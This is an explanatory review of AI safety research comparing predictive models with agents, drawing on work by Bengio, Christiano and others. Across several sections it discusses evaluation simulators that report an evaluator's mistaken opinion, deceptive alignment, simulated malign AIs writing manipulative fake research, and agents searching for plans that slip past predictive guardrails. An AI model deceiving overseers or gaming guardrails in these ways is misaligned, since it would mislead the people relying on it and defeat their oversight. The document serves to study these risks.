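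The predictor still has to learn f, and old data may contain little evidence about how people react to its forecasts. If the predictor estimated f(p) as 0.3 + 0.4p, the scaffold would publish 0.5, but the true probability would be 0.55. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating simple situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### Choosing between several self-consistent predictions

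Forecasts of a bank run can be self-fulfilling, since customers who expect one withdraw their money. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run, and the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. An accurate forecast can therefore accompany a safe bank or one that will probably fail.

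| Method | Does it have a unique optimum? | What determines the forecast for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the half Brier loss, including the report's effects | Yes in this case, but it is false: a report of 100% makes the true probability 95% | The scoring rule |
| Training only on the past | Yes, for outcomes the predictor could not affect | How the network generalises |
| Repeated retraining | Only if there is one self-consistent report | The starting forecast: 59% leads to 10%, and 61% leads to 90% |
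| Scoring only the inaccuracy | Only if there is one self-consistent report | Nothing in the score, since all three reports tie |
| Zero-sum scoring of conditional forecasts | In equilibrium, for forecasts about the chosen action | The user's choice of action, but a bank run depends on thousands of customers |
| Predictions as interventions | Yes, for each question about what would follow from publishing a given answer | The scaffold's written criteria |

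Under Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold could publish a prediction of 10% because a bank run is harmful. The design requires explicit criteria that people can audit. This gives the system a goal, but the goal is in code that people can read rather than in the predictor's parameters.

Without such criteria, even a perfectly calibrated predictor could control events. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The marker steps right with whatever probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every report in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could guide the marker to any target by reporting 3/4 when the marker is to the left of the target and 1/4 when it is to the right.

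A proposed symmetry condition is meant to limit how a predictor can steer the marker. If the predictor favours steps to the right at position −5, it must favour steps to the left equally strongly at position 5, so it cannot pull the marker towards position 10 from both sides of zero. It could still keep the marker near zero, because that target is its own mirror image.

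## Whether the distribution the predictor learns is the one we want

A scoring rule compares a prediction with a recorded outcome, so under a strictly proper rule the best report is the distribution of the records. The records can differ from the facts people want to know. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A predictor that learns from the station's records minimizes its loss by giving "no wind" a probability of 1, even during a storm.

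*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a predictor as a model of the world combined with a model of a "camera", the process that turns the world into data. For a language model, the camera covers everything from what people put online to how developers collect and filter the text. In an example the paper borrows, a real camera films a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage may look as if nothing had happened, so even a perfect prediction of the footage would not reveal the theft. Users can ask what is likely to happen if the camera shows a diamond, but they cannot directly ask what is likely to happen if the diamond is there.

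### Truth and the evaluator's opinion

An AI system may know things that the people training it cannot check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training a system to report such knowledge and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution. In one of its examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and all the labels in training are right. The model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think of it. Both policies get full reward in training, but they give different answers about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to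 notice.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the system's own model of the world rates it as the most probable one. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on at least one other distribution.
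- The training method is indifferent between systems that behave optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable true answer and matching the evaluator. They have the same optimal policies throughout training but lead to different answers wherever the evaluator is wrong. The CoinRun agents ran past the moved coin because of the same kind of ambiguity.

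The theorem depends heavily on the indifference condition. It shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training favours some policies over others, for example simpler ones, and nobody knows whether the truth or an engineer's opinion is generally simpler for a network to compute. The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computations, to provide other kinds of feedback.

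The assumption that the developers and the system share one set of variables also makes the problem easier than it really is, because it gives every question a clear meaning in the system's model of the world. An advanced system might model the world with quite different variables, and it would then be hard even to define an honest answer.

### Does the theorem apply to predictors?

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. The systems in the theorem assert a single answer, such as "the code is correct", but the argument extends easily to a predictor that reports a probability. Let p be the probability that some code is correct and e the probability that the engineer calls it correct. If p and e are equal in every context that the training data cover, log loss has one best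 report in each of those contexts, and a predictor of the truth and a predictor of the engineer both give it. The training loss therefore does not distinguish between the two predictors, even though p and e can differ in other contexts.

The theorem is consistent with the uniqueness result for scoring rules. The optimum is unique only where there are data, but people want to know the truth about cases the data don't cover.

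If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, uniqueness makes things worse. Suppose that 90% of code snippets of a certain kind contain a hidden bug, and that the engineer misses 80% of these bugs but never rejects good code. The engineer then approves a share of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

of these snippets. A predictor trained on the labels with log loss has a unique best report of 82%, although only 10% of the snippets are correct. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for single answers. If the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, in the sense that the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. (This second theorem holds for almost all environments of a certain type, in which answers affect nothing but the reward. It therefore leaves out performative predictions.)

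Random mistakes do less harm to single answers than to probabilities. If an evaluator reverses one label in ten at random, a statement with a 90% chance of being true gets the label "true" 82% of the time. "True" is still the best single answer, but the probability is wrong. Developers can correct for the mistakes only if they know the error rate.

### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues (2026), one of whom is also an author of the impossibility theorem, try to avoid the problem by changing the data. Before training, software would rewrite every source as one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For instance, the software would replace the sentence "The Earth is constantly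 accelerating upward" with the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim on its website in 2025.

Whether the claim itself is true then becomes a latent variable, which the predictor must infer because the data don't state it. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record. Whenever someone asserts a claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

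Suppose three chemists independently report that a compound dissolves in water. Before reading the reports, the predictor gives this claim a probability of 50%. It also gives each chemist an 80% chance of reporting the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The three reports multiply the odds by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19, so the probability rises to 95%. If the second and third chemists copied the first, the reports count as one and the probability rises to only 73%. A predictor that imitated the most common statement would give the same answer in both cases.

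Users could then ask whether a piece of code is correct or whether an engineer would say it is, and the two questions would have different answers. Training uses the engineer's label as evidence about the code and no longer as the right answer to the first question, so it doesn't reward the predictor for agreeing with the engineer.

However, communication acts alone cannot make the latent variable mean "true". In the chemistry example, one could swap the variable's two values, supposing that chemists report solubility 80% of the time when it is false and 30% of the time when it is true, and predict exactly the same reports. A few measurements of solubility would show which version is right, but there are no such measurements for many claims about history, politics or people's motives.

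Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement's meaning is tied to a large network of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A variable with a deviant meaning would need a longer description and would explain this network less well. They also argue that facts usually cause beliefs, so a single fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. This is plausible if people's errors vary. But if almost everyone shares a mistake, "what people believe" explains their statements better than the truth does. The predictor then needs evidence beyond those statements to distinguish what people believe from what is true.

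The paper presents these claims as assumptions that researchers should test, not as theorems. One suggested test is to ask about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something a person said, and check whether the answers differ when they should. The paper sets out requirements for the software that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it assumes the software will make occasional errors.

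Bengio and colleagues also concede that their design does not fully solve ELK. Users can ask only about what a statement can express, and a network might contain information that never appears in the Explainer's proposals. They argue that their safety case doesn't need a complete solution, because serious harm would still require many coordinated errors. But a predictor could be safe in this sense and still answer questions about what is true with the evaluator's opinion.

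### Predicting agents

People write to sell things, argue, plan and sometimes deceive, and a model that predicts their text accurately has to predict how these goals affect what they write. Janus generalized this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goals, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

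A model need not share the goals of the agent it simulates. When writing a thriller, it can plan a smuggler's route in one paragraph and have the smuggler arrested in the next. But someone who acts on the text can be harmed whether or not the model shares the agent's goals. If a prompt makes a fraudster the most likely author, an accurate predictor writes what a fraudster would write, and a predictor that wrote something more honest would get a worse expected score. The unique optimum of predictive training therefore includes goal-directed behaviour wherever the people who wrote the data were pursuing goals.

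*Conditioning Predictive Models* is mainly concerned with text by other AI systems. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to an AI writer. This is weak evidence, because developers had also trained that version to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The paper's main argument doesn't rely on this example.

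A prompt gives the model evidence about who wrote the text, and the better the output users request, the less likely it is that a person produced it. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by excellent humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022.

Suppose someone prompts a model with the title page of a complete solution to AI alignment, dated next year. The model assigns a 1 in 1,000,000 chance to people publishing such a solution by then. It assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign superintelligent AI will exist, and a 1 in 10 chance that this AI would publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. The fake therefore has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which makes it ten times as likely as a real solution. An accurate model would write the fake about 91% of the time.

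This can happen even if no malign AI exists, since the model only has to consider one possible. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. The paper compares it to a human researcher who is trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice would be unwise to follow.

The paper considers several remedies and finds limits to each:

| Remedy | Limitation |
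|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Describe a world in which AI is less likely, for example after a disaster destroys the chip factories | An AI that already exists could have faked the evidence of the disaster |
| Train only on old data | The model knows less and can answer fewer questions |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The filter would have to be almost perfect, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wants |
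| Divide the work into many short, plausible tasks | If each run has an independent 1% chance of simulating a malign AI, 100 runs will produce one on average |
| Ask only for what people could plausibly produce | The method cannot reach far beyond human ability |

A predictive model starts with some estimate of the chance that an AI able to fake any observation already exists. No prompt can make the model's probability that such an AI wrote the text lower than this estimate. If a prompt describes something less likely than that, the AI becomes the better explanation for the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* nevertheless describes careful prompting as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models, but says it is unlikely to work at arbitrarily high levels of capability.

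Recording text as communication acts reduces this danger, because users would ask for the probability that a statement is true instead of asking for more text. A manipulative essay becomes evidence about its author. But Bengio and colleagues argue that one could, in principle, recover an ordinary text predictor from their system by asking how likely each possible next word is. Anyone who sampled from the answers would bring the simulated authors back. The paper's guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent.

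### Hypotheses that contain agents

A predictor can also go wrong because of its prior. The best-known example is Solomonoff induction. Like the imitator Cohen and colleagues studied, this idealised method considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes its prior, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

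In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this prior could be "malign". Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that predictors elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions. They could then display a copy of such a predictor's data in an easily located part of their universe. A program that simulates their universe and reads off the display would predict the data correctly for as long as the beings chose. At a crucial moment, they could change the display to influence whoever relies on the prediction.

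This matters only if the beings' program is short enough. An honest program must describe the laws of our universe and locate one sensor within it, which may take many bits. The beings can instead choose a place that is easy to describe. If their program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with 1,024 times the weight, and the data do not change this ratio as long as both programs predict equally well.

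A few false predictions would eliminate the advantage. Suppose the honest program gives an event a probability of 0.5, the beings' program gives it 0.001, and the event happens. The ratio falls from 1,024 to about 2. A second such error reduces it to about 0.004, and the predictor then relies almost entirely on the honest program. So the beings could carry out one or two large deceptions before losing their influence. These would have a negligible effect on average loss, but the beings would choose the moment when a false prediction did the most damage.

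*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the beings could do this. They exist only inside one of the programs that the predictor considers, yet they have to understand the predictor well enough to control it. They would need to work out what it does using much less computation than running it takes. One reply to the essay is that such shortcuts are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

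A different objection is that the prior may be right. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes this as Wyeth's original view. By this reasoning, if ideal reasoners would conclude that we may live in a simulation whose creators will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously, and calling the prediction an attack would be misleading. Wyeth later moved away from this view somewhat. A commenter on the essay suggested that the problem has more to do with decisions than with beliefs. The creators gain by interfering only if people act on the resulting predictions, so a firm policy of not acting on them would remove the creators' reason to interfere.

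Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure this would be. An objective is outer aligned if a system that performed optimally on it would be acceptable. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a system that pursues the objective. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* classifies malign priors as an inner alignment problem. It defines optimal performance as the lowest possible loss on all the data a model ever receives, including during use. The beings must make a false prediction at some point to influence anyone, so a predictor under their control is not optimal, though it can look optimal in every test before that prediction.

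A critic replied that "prediction" is not a well-defined objective until someone chooses a prior. Nobody can calculate a model's loss on future data, so developers must optimise something else, such as agreement with a particular prior after updating on the data so far. If that prior is malign, even a model that optimises this objective perfectly will be malign. The critic granted that prediction could still be called outer aligned if it is defined by the real future, but said that the entire problem is then to find the model that predicts that future correctly.

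The disagreement is partly about words, but the choice of target has practical consequences. If the target is the true distribution with unlimited data, more data will eventually expose the beings' program. If the target is the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, as in the 2026 design, that program gets whatever weight the prior and the data imply, and more computation would bring the predictor closer to the malign answer.

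The prior that Bengio and colleagues want also favours short descriptions, so it is the kind that Christiano's argument is about. They expect the mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan to occupy only a small part of the space of possible models. That isn't quite enough, because the prior gives shorter programs more weight. One program of 100 bits has as much weight as 1,024 programs of 110 bits, so malign programs could be rare and still dominate the posterior if they were short. The paper's bound on dangerous predictors would not reveal this, because it uses the posterior's own estimates of harm.

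## Whether this is a reason to train predictors instead of agents

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that if the predictive training objective for Scientist AI has only one best solution, more computing power should bring the system closer to it, making it safer as well as more accurate. They contrasted this with evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception when developers train them with more computation.

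The full argument for preferring predictors has several steps:

1. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a predictive objective has one optimum.
2. Training brings a predictor close to that optimum in the cases where people will use it.
3. Rewarding an agent does not determine its goal, so a capable agent may pursue the wrong goal in new situations.
4. A predictor's mistakes in new situations are less dangerous than an agent's competent pursuit of the wrong goal.
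5. Predictors can do enough of the work people want from advanced AI, without becoming part of a system as dangerous as the agents they replace.
6. Developers should therefore train predictors and not agents.

Strictly proper scoring rules provably have a single optimum, as long as predictions don't affect the outcomes used to score them. There is also good evidence that reward doesn't determine an agent's goal, both from theorems on inferring rewards and from experiments such as CoinRun, where agents trained to reach a coin ran past it once it was moved. But the case for training predictors instead of agents depends mostly on other premises, which the theorem about scoring rules doesn't prove.

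### The same gap on both sides

Suppose developers could train an agent on every situation it would ever meet, with a correct reward and one best action in each. Training to the optimum would then determine everything the agent did. Several goals might still explain its behaviour, but the differences between them would never affect its actions. In the umbrella example, training on every forecast from 0 to 1 would determine the agent's threshold exactly.

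Real training leaves out some situations, and it doesn't determine how an agent or a predictor will behave in them. This is true of the predictor because its loss doesn't depend on what it predicts in contexts that never appear in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts this and warns that if all we know about a model is that developers trained it to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

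| | Predictor trained with log loss | Agent with one best action in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in covered cases | One best answer | One best answer |
| Outputs in other cases | Open | Open |
| Internal computations, including any goal | Open | Open |

The two columns are identical. The thesis finds a contrast only because it compares a predictor's outputs with an agent's goal.

A Bayesian objective closes part of the gap by using a prior to determine the answers that the data leave open. Developers could in principle do the same for an agent by specifying a prior over environments and a reward for everything that might happen in them. The hard part would be writing that reward, because no dataset lists the value of every possible future in the way that text already contains the next word.

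### Replies to the coverage objection

One reply is that predictive training covers far more cases than reinforcement learning and grades every prediction separately. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an online essay about AI that people can correct and shut down, argues that sparse rewards leave too much "wiggle room". Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 1 for niceness and for correctness, and the reward is the sum. A nice but false answer, a rude but correct one, and one that is mediocre on both counts could all earn 1. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning harms calibration for a similar reason, because the reward doesn't include calibration.

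Developers can narrow this difference by grading agents more often and on more qualities, and an agent that starts out as a language model keeps what it learned from the text. The text also lacks some of the cases that matter most, such as plans no one has thought of.

A second reply is that a predictor's errors need not all favour one outcome. Suppose 100 forecasts guide a company's choice of suppliers, and each is wrong by 0.1. If the errors are in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the average error is typically about 0.01. If the system is trying to enrich one supplier, every error favours that supplier and the average stays at 0.1. Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely on this difference. They argue that it takes optimisation to reliably reach an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach, and that optimisation needs some signal of progress, which their training withholds.

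A network's errors can all be biased in the same direction without the network having a goal, as with the one that treats all flattery as harmless. Unlike an agent, such a network wouldn't look for another way to the same result if someone blocked the first. This argument is less reassuring where a single mistake could be disastrous. Bengio and colleagues leave harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside their safety argument.

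The third reply is that training on a fixed collection of text never strengthens a habit because of its effects on the outside world. A robot that learns from reward gets better at changing its surroundings because the changes bring reward, whereas training on fixed text can lower a network's loss only by changing the network's parameters. The network might still acquire a habit of changing the outside world in another way, for example because a network with that habit happens to be simple.

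None of these replies depends on training having a single optimum. The case for predictors so far rests more on broad data and on training that doesn't reward consequences. A unique optimum is not enough, since the bank-run forecast also had a unique best report when training included the report's effects, and that report was false. It is also unnecessary, since a system trained only to guess the likelier outcome in old records is never rewarded for influencing anything, even though it has many equally good probability reports.

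### Agents that predict well

A system with its own goals could also achieve the lowest possible log loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several things that a network trained on text might be. One is a model of the world that outputs the most likely next observation. Another is an agent that wants power and predicts accurately during training to avoid being altered, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Both systems give the same probabilities on the training data, so the loss does not distinguish them.

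The paper nevertheless calls predictors the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, because prediction is such a simple goal. Any network that predicts text well needs a detailed model of the world, whatever its goal. Given that model, the goal "output the most likely next token" takes little extra description, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot.

Suppose, for illustration, that specifying prediction takes 30 extra bits, a simple power-seeking goal takes 25 and human preferences take 500. If each bit halves the chance that training produces a network with that goal, the power-seeking goal is 32 times as likely as prediction and about 10¹⁴³ times as likely as the goal of satisfying human preferences. In this example, prediction has a much better chance against a simple dangerous goal than human preferences do.

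Two further features of predictive training make deception less likely. Information about its own situation improves a network's predictions only slightly, so the network may learn it late in training. Next-token training also scores each output immediately, whereas deception benefits only a system with goals about the future.

The paper also gives two reasons to doubt that this favors training predictors over agents. First, a predictor has to represent which source of data it is predicting, which adds complexity. A power-seeking system could do without that representation and work out during use which predictions would serve it best. The paper suggests keeping data collection simple to reduce this difference in complexity. Second, predicting people requires some ability to plan, because people plan, and later training could lead the network to use that ability for its own goals.

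### Telling predictors from agents

Predictors and agents should respond differently to some kinds of evidence. Suppose a prompt contains many examples of a model giving harmful advice. An agent whose goal is to help should ignore them and give good advice, whereas a predictor should infer that the text comes from a bad adviser and continue it with more harmful advice.

Another test is to tell a model what most helpful AI systems do in some situation. This should change a predictor's answers more than an agent's, because the predictor is estimating what such systems would say. But an agent may also change its answers, since other systems' choices are evidence about what helps, so the test is better at ranking several models than at classifying one.

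Repeated sampling can also help distinguish a deceptive model from a predictor simulating one. If 99% of deceptive AI systems would recognise a trap, a model that is one of those 99% will avoid it however often developers set it. A predictor simulating some unknown deceptive system should fall for it about 1% of the time, so 300 attempts would catch it at least once with 95% probability.

These tests work only if the model believes what developers tell it. A capable agent could also recognise a test and answer as a predictor would. Still, a dangerous simulation is easier to deal with than a dangerous agent, because developers can change the simulation by changing the evidence in the prompt.

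### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI is an attempt to separate prediction from goals throughout a system. In the 2026 version, the Predictor trains on the rewritten dataset of observations and communication acts to give probabilities for statements. It can answer directly, or the Explainer can first propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor rates these too, and averaging over several such explanations gives a more careful answer.

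The scaffold controls which questions are asked and how the answers are used, so any pursuit of goals belongs in the scaffold. The Predictor has a harder time carrying out a plan across many answers because it keeps no memory between questions.

Because training must be consequence-invariant, developers cannot even choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on the results of using them. They can still train it to answer questions about consequences.

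Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Under their definition, swapping the labels of two future outcomes that the prior treats as exactly alike must leave every score unchanged. Suppose one predictor's answers would lead people towards such an outcome, A, and an equally accurate predictor's answers would lead them towards its counterpart, B. If the objective scored the first predictor better, swapping the labels would reverse the ranking, which the definition rules out. The definition does not cover outcomes that the past already determines, and Bengio and colleagues concede that observing a system's behaviour is a poor way to check for the property.

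The scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail before it releases an answer or takes an action. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a serious outage at 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 3 in 10,000 with it. The log-odds rise by 1.1, so a guardrail that limits the rise to 0.69 would block the patch. The 2025 paper recommends a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain.

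Someone still has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that an imperfect definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, so it can't corrupt what the Predictor learns.

The scaffold may also ask an untrusted agent for proposals, which makes the whole system an agent even if the Predictor isn't one. The paper's bound on dangerous predictors doesn't show that such systems are safe, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors. An agent that searches for plans could find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, an agent that submits 1,000 independent harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

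*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared agents with no outside risk predictions, agents with optional predictions, and agents whose actions could be blocked by the predictions, and found that the predictions did not always improve safety. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes a similar arrangement, in which ordinary software calls a predictor only for what the software cannot do itself. An ideal predictor is indifferent to being switched off, so shutting down the system can be as simple as stopping the software. According to the essay, such a predictor could still write a dangerous plan if asked to predict one, but the danger should be easier to detect because the network would have no incentive to hide the plan's purpose in its internal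 computations.

### Imitating people

A predictor of human actions can act by doing whatever it predicts a person would do. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems of this kind would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and then allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, so better imitation makes this outcome less likely.

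Here the known optimum does real work. Developers can describe what perfect training would produce, and the description is of something fairly safe. The doubts concern systems that fall short of it or diverge outside the training data, and Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments about how this could happen:

- **Planning what to think about.** A good predictor has to direct its own attention, and the part that does so might seize the world's computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends with the prediction, so the simplest model of its choices stops there.
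- **Optimal action.** "Achieve X in the best possible way" may be simpler to describe than "achieve X as a person would". But people never take over the world just to make sure of X, so the data clearly distinguish the two.
- **Stories about rogue AI.** A system might continue a story in which an AI takes over. A human author couldn't write a plan that would really work, and neither would an accurate imitation of one.
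- **Planning routines.** Imitating a person who plans requires an ability to plan. Computing a plan as part of a prediction, however, is different from carrying it out.
- **Beings in simulated universes.** In Christiano's argument about malign priors, such beings broadcast data in order to influence predictors. They would have to pick out our world and a location in it, which is as hard for them as for an honest hypothesis. A hypothesis that samples directly from the worlds they might choose would be simpler than one that includes the beings.
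- **Deceptive alignment.** During training, a hidden agent's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should wear the agent away.

Cohen and Hutter say the last reply is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. Their claim also covers only imitation. They consider agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous and want regulators to treat the two separately.

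In 2025, Bengio and colleagues were less reassured by human-like behaviour, because people deceive each other and try to preserve themselves. A system that learned these tendencies from text could run as many parallel copies that share information quickly. The fact that no individual has ever controlled humanity is weak evidence that a million fast copies of an ambitious person could not. The safety of imitation is also easy to lose. Earlier work led by Cohen on penalties towards an imitator showed that an agent can stay close to the imitator by the usual measure and still behave quite unlike a person.

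### Competition from agents

Even if predictors are safer, people may not be content with them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems limited to giving information will lose out to systems that act. People ask for directions, for example, because they want to get somewhere.

Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, making the AI infinitely fast at most doubles the overall speed, so firms have a growing incentive to remove the person. In competitions that paired people with chess programs, the human partners helped at first. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

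Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be better at learning, because they can choose data about what they don't yet understand. In an experiment comparing several treatments, for instance, an agent can learn more from the same number of trials by assigning more of them to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate. It can also decide how long to think and which tools to use. And since an agent can always choose to just answer questions, the best agent can never be worse than the best tool.

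This last argument compares the best possible systems. It assumes, as Branwen notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also doesn't show that training would produce an agent that uses its extra abilities for the developers' purposes, which is the point in dispute.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* replies that predictors can also manage their own attention, and probably must in order to predict well. The paper expresses optimism that a model predicting people can match an agent up to the level of the most capable humans, because it can predict people who plan, but it concedes that agents will do better beyond that level. Letting a predictor manage its own attention is also risky, because if it searches for useful algorithms while computing an answer, it might find and run a harmful one. A predictor would have no reason to avoid this, unlike an agent with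 good goals.

### Reinforcement learning after prediction

Developers train most language models first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, so they rarely have to choose between the two. The benefits of predictive training therefore depend on what remains of it after reinforcement learning.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers the hypothesis that a model trained with human feedback is still a predictor. On this view, the training works like an elaborate prompt, and the model predicts what a highly rated assistant would write. The paper calls this plausible but uncertain, and describes two ways it could be false. Training might discard most of the model's knowledge of assistants and keep only the planning ability it used to predict them, so that the model now does its own planning. Or the right kind of assistant might be so complicated to specify that training instead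 produces a simpler agent that works out what earns reward.

Mixing in more predictive training or adding a KL penalty could help, since the model would have to remain a good general predictor. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became increasingly sensitive to the grader, which shows that reinforcement learning can change what drives a model's choices. This finding doesn't settle whether the model has become an agent or is predicting one that cares about the grader.

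*Using predictors in corrigible systems* suggests getting useful behaviour without the second stage. Developers could label each training text by quality, then put the label for good text in the prompt when they use the model. A model trained on chess games labelled by skill can play at the level specified in its prompt, and sometimes a little above any level in its data. The training remains purely predictive, but the model still has to learn from the labels what people mean by "good".

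### Adding the goal afterwards

A decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as on the forecast, as in the umbrella and heart-attack examples. People who train a predictor therefore still have to choose a goal later. A program that picks whichever action has the best predicted score is an agent, and a badly chosen score can lead it to pick, for example, actions that merely make people look happy on camera.

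The delay can nevertheless improve results. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested the common practice of including the user's priorities in the training loss. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, developers often give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. The alternative is to train with ordinary log loss and convert each probability q afterwards to

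99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A 5% chance of pneumonia becomes 0.84, so the system flags the patient.

Autor and colleagues prove that this converted value is also the unique best prediction under the weighted loss, so the two methods would give identical answers if learning were perfect. They then trained image classifiers both ways, five times for each task, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. The table shows how much better the second method (ordinary training, then conversion) did on average. The last column measures correct decisions, with the same weights.

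| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Improvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung (chest X-rays) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart (chest X-rays) | 4.5% | None |
| Infiltration (chest X-rays) | 1.4% | None |
| Cats (ten types of image) | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (100 types of image) | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Ordinary training did better even on the loss that weighted training was meant to minimise. Autor and colleagues explain this by separating the incentive to choose well from the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is already 0.99 for a patient with an even chance of pneumonia, so learning more about that patient changes the prediction little. If a network learns to divide such patients into two equal groups, with chances of 90% and 10%, the ordinary log loss falls by 53% but the weighted loss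 falls by only 31%.

Both objectives have a single optimum, so the advantage of ordinary training comes from how networks learn before they reach it. The improvement in decisions was often tiny. Autor and colleagues note that weighting might help where early learning is very easy. Their experiments compared two ways of training a classifier and involved no agents.

Keeping the goal separate also makes it easier to change. If doctors decide that a missed case is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they can change one number, and the threshold for flagging a patient rises from 1% to about 5% without retraining. Few goals are that simple, though. A scaffold that planned for a company or a government would need a far longer description of what people want, and the Predictor's accuracy would not show whether that description was right.
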